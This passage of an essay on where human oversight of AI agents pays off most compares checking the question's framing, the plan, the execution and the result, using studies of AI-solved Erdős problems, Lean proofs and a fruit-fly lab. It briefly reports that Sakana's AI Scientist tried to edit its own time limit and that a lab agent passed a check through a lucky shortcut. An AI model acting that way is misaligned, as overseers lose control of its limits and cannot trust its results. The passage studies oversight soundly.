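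Aletheia checked its own work and returned 212 answers that it rated as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded them, set aside 12 as ambiguous, and classified the other 200 as follows.

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct as written, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

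Faulty mathematics was much more common than a misread problem, so there were many errors for a check of the work to find. Some of the 137 answers with flawed mathematics may also have been based on a misreading, so the count of 50 misread problems is a minimum.

However, after the mathematicians removed the flawed answers, 50 of the remaining 63 (79%) answered the wrong question. A check for correctness alone would pass all 50. As checks on the work improve, framing errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors, even if they become no more common.

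People caught these 50 errors before publication, so the study doesn't show that framing errors always escape later review. Reviewers miss them when they check only whether the answer is right. Actuaries, for example, made this mistake when they judged the health algorithm by how well it predicted cost. Feng and colleagues' experts checked whether the answers were right and also asked what Erdős had wanted to know, so in effect they checked the frame when they reviewed the result.

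The longest and most laborious step for Feng and colleagues was finding out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. They had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part.

Adding the definitions on Bloom's website to each request might have taken an afternoon and would probably have avoided some of this work. Most of the misreadings arose because Aletheia had not received those definitions, and some technical terms have more than one valid meaning. "Completeness", for example, has a strong and a weak sense.

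No quick check would have caught some of the others. One problem asks for an infinite graph, a network of points and links. Colouring it so that linked points always differ must take uncountably many colours, yet every finite piece of it must contain a large set of points with no links between them. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as posted, and the website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he stated it correctly in two others. A stronger version of the problem was missing a limit on the size of the whole graph. The team learned of the mistake only when it consulted outside experts.

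The 79% figure is a poor guide to other work. Leaving out a condition often makes a problem easier, so a system that tries 700 problems will tend to solve the faulty ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, raises the same concern about its own formal statements. It also mentions that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that another AI system had resolved and found none that had been translated wrongly. With no errors in 44 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, far below 79%. How often a system answers the wrong question evidently depends on where the questions come from and how carefully they were prepared.

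### What a proof checker leaves open

As the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture showed, a proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement is the one people meant. Given a formal statement and a proposed proof, the program tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and whether the last step is the statement. Its input doesn't include the claim the mathematician had in mind, so it has nothing to compare the statement with.

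Even a statement with no missing condition can go wrong, because formal languages sometimes differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, a widely used language for checked proofs, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone wants to state that taking *b* away from *a* and then adding it back gives *a*, and writes

(*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*

for all counting numbers. In ordinary arithmetic this is obviously true. In Lean it is false, because (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5. The mistake was to write the statement for counting numbers instead of integers, which include negative numbers.

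A second formal translation can help catch mistakes. If two people translate the same sentence separately, the checker can establish whether their versions are equivalent, and a difference would reveal a mistake. But both people could misunderstand the sentence in the same way, so someone still has to read a version and decide whether it is the one they meant. Trying the statement on cases with known answers takes less work. Trying 3 and 5 would have taken seconds and exposed the problem with subtraction.

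Sometimes the original question has no clear meaning to preserve. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle, and describes the problem as the first Erdős problem recognised as solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution found. While AI systems were working on it, the website's wording of the problem was vague and Erdős's intent was unclear. Lean could confirm the proof of one precise version, but people had to judge whether that version was a fair reading of the problem.

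Proof checking in Lean most clearly supports the claim about oversight. It catches nearly every error in a proof and takes almost no human time, so *r* for those errors is close to 1 and a person who rereads the proof for mistakes prevents very little harm. Checking the statement is a better use of her time. The same reasoning applies to any verifiable task, meaning one whose answer a fixed procedure can check, as long as the procedure is thorough. Software tests are usually less thorough than Lean. Feng and colleagues add that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so a system that has to work in Lean has less to draw on.

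### Work that no machine can check

The case for checking the work is stronger when a task has no fixed test of success, as is true of much work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on verifiable tasks and how well they do on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

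If they are right, it would be unwise to approve a good research question and then leave an agent alone, because the agent may well do the research badly and no program will detect it. In the formula, *p* for the work is high and *r* is low. *TasteVal* doesn't refute this, since the models that used experiments more efficiently than specialists had a fixed measure of success. However, a few rejected papers are limited evidence for a growing gap, and rejection alone doesn't show whether the question or the research was at fault.

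Kapoor and colleagues also object to relying on any single safeguard. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and they consider the most neglected to be resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. On this view, an hour spent preparing to undo a bad rota could be worth more than an hour spent trying to avoid one. The formula allows for this, because good preparation reduces *L* for every kind of error, including those nobody thought to look for.

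Tao argues that people should put more effort into checking finished results. He describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have already solved but never posted online. In its second round, experts refereed answers from four AI systems to ten problems. Seven of the ten received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. Because the contributors had already solved the problems, they were unlikely to have asked the wrong questions, so nearly all the errors a person could usefully catch were in the answers.

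Tao expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, so he would let journals use AI to filter out badly written or poorly attributed papers and leave experts time for the rest. He would still keep human referees, partly because he wants mathematicians to gain understanding. The formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only harm prevented. Approving a well-posed question in advance would do little to help mathematicians gain that understanding.

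### Errors that a sound frame doesn't prevent

Data & Society's report treats steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards as separate needs, each with its own limits, and rejects the idea that there is one best place for oversight. Steering covers much of what a person does at the framing and planning stages, such as explaining the task and restricting which files an agent may touch.

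The report's best example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. The researchers had filmed flies while a small light went on and off, and they asked an agent to compare the flies' speeds in each condition. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

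The goal was right and the answer was acceptable, so neither checking the frame nor checking the final number would have exposed the fault. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

Someone who favours checking the frame could reply that the frame lacked a constraint, and the researchers should have told the agent to average each fly separately. They had debated this point. A sparse prompt leaves an agent free to invent a poor method, but a detailed one takes a scientist a long time to write and may contain most of the solution, which defeats the purpose of delegating. People can add a constraint after seeing an agent break it, but they can't list every convention of their field in advance.

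An agent can also ignore a constraint it was given. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist system in 2024, some experiments exceeded the time limit. Instead of making them run faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. In July 2026, agents did serious harm while pursuing a legitimate task, and a sound frame would not have prevented that harm.

But monitoring and auditing take a lot of time. Data & Society describes a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them. An agent that usually works correctly can be even harder to supervise, because people stop paying attention.

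The laboratory found an easier way to check one of its tasks, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so a researcher could plot both and quickly see whether the lines rose and fell in opposition. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the plot could miss some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused them could shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

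Data & Society shows that each kind of oversight catches errors the others miss, but some kinds may still deserve more time than others. The report does reveal two weaknesses in ranking them by formula. First, checks affect one another. By auditing the fruit-fly analysis, the laboratory also learns what to put in its next prompt, and the formula doesn't count that benefit. Second, *d* and *h* depend on the tools people have. The report recommends that developers let users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it. If that cut an audit from ten hours to one, the ranking could change even if the errors stayed the same.

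### Approving a frame once or returning to it

A single approval catches only what is wrong, and visible, on the day. Even a sound frame can go out of date, for example when the care homes that take the hospital's patients stop accepting them at weekends. Suppose a project lasts 12 weeks and there is a 5% chance each week that such a change makes the frame wrong from then on. If nobody looks at it again, the chance that it is wrong by the end is

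1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The table shows how long the hospital could expect to work from a wrong frame, assuming that every review catches and corrects the problem.

| Reviews after the first approval | Expected time with a wrong frame |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 weeks |
| Two, after weeks 4 and 8 | 1.4 weeks |
| Eleven, one after each week but the last | 0.6 weeks |

The first two reviews together save almost two weeks, while the next nine save less than one. Real reviews will miss some changes, but a few well-placed reviews are still likely to provide most of the benefit.

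It is better to check the frame just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as publishing the rota or signing a contract with a care home, than at dates set by the calendar. Correcting the frame before that step takes mostly the agent's time, but if it is corrected afterwards, the hospital may lose money and goodwill.

The other natural time for a check is when something surprising happens. The manager could tell the agent to stop and ask her when two requirements conflict, when it wants to treat something as fixed that she never mentioned, or when the first wait falls but the total stay doesn't. Participants in Langer and colleagues' seminar also heard about checks that begin when an affected person asks for one. A patient's complaint about a night on a trolley could prompt such a check, which might reveal a fault that wouldn't have surprised the manager or the agent.

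Checking the frame only when a result is surprising misses some errors, because a wrong frame can produce exactly the figures that everyone expected. Scheduled reviews are meant to catch those errors, while surprising results can prompt checks between reviews. However, people who are asked to approve a request every few minutes soon stop reading the requests.

A pause is also useless if the manager can't tell what has changed. Data & Society points out that agents often revise their plans as they work, and that users asked to approve an intermediate step struggle to reconstruct how the agent got there. The agent could show her its current answers to the four questions that make up the frame, with changes marked, instead of a log. If "care home places" has moved from what may be changed to what is fixed, she can see that in a few seconds and object.

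### Which check comes first for which task

The quantities in the formula vary with the kind of work, so the best place for the first hour of human attention does too.

| Kind of task | First check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed procedure tests the work thoroughly, as with a formal proof | Frame | Most of the errors left are in the question |
| People dispute the goal, or the harm appears slowly and is permanent, as with a safety rule | Frame | Later checks come after the damage |
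| The goal is settled, but nobody can change the method once work begins, as with a drug trial | Plan | A faulty design wastes everything that follows |
| The goal is settled, but one action could do great damage, as with payments or live databases | Execution | The loss can occur within seconds |
| Nobody can score the work automatically, but people can reject it before using it, as with a research paper | Result, including how the agent reached it | Errors in the work are common and machines miss them |
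| The work is cheap to redo and shows its faults quickly, as with a draft or prototype | Result | People learn what they want by reacting to it |

A project can move from one row to another. While the hospital's agent is only drafting rotas, the manager can learn a lot from the drafts. When the hospital has to choose a rota for the next six months, she needs to examine the choice of wait first. If the agent then gets permission to change the live staffing system, someone should restrict what it can overwrite before it starts, even if everyone agrees on the goal.
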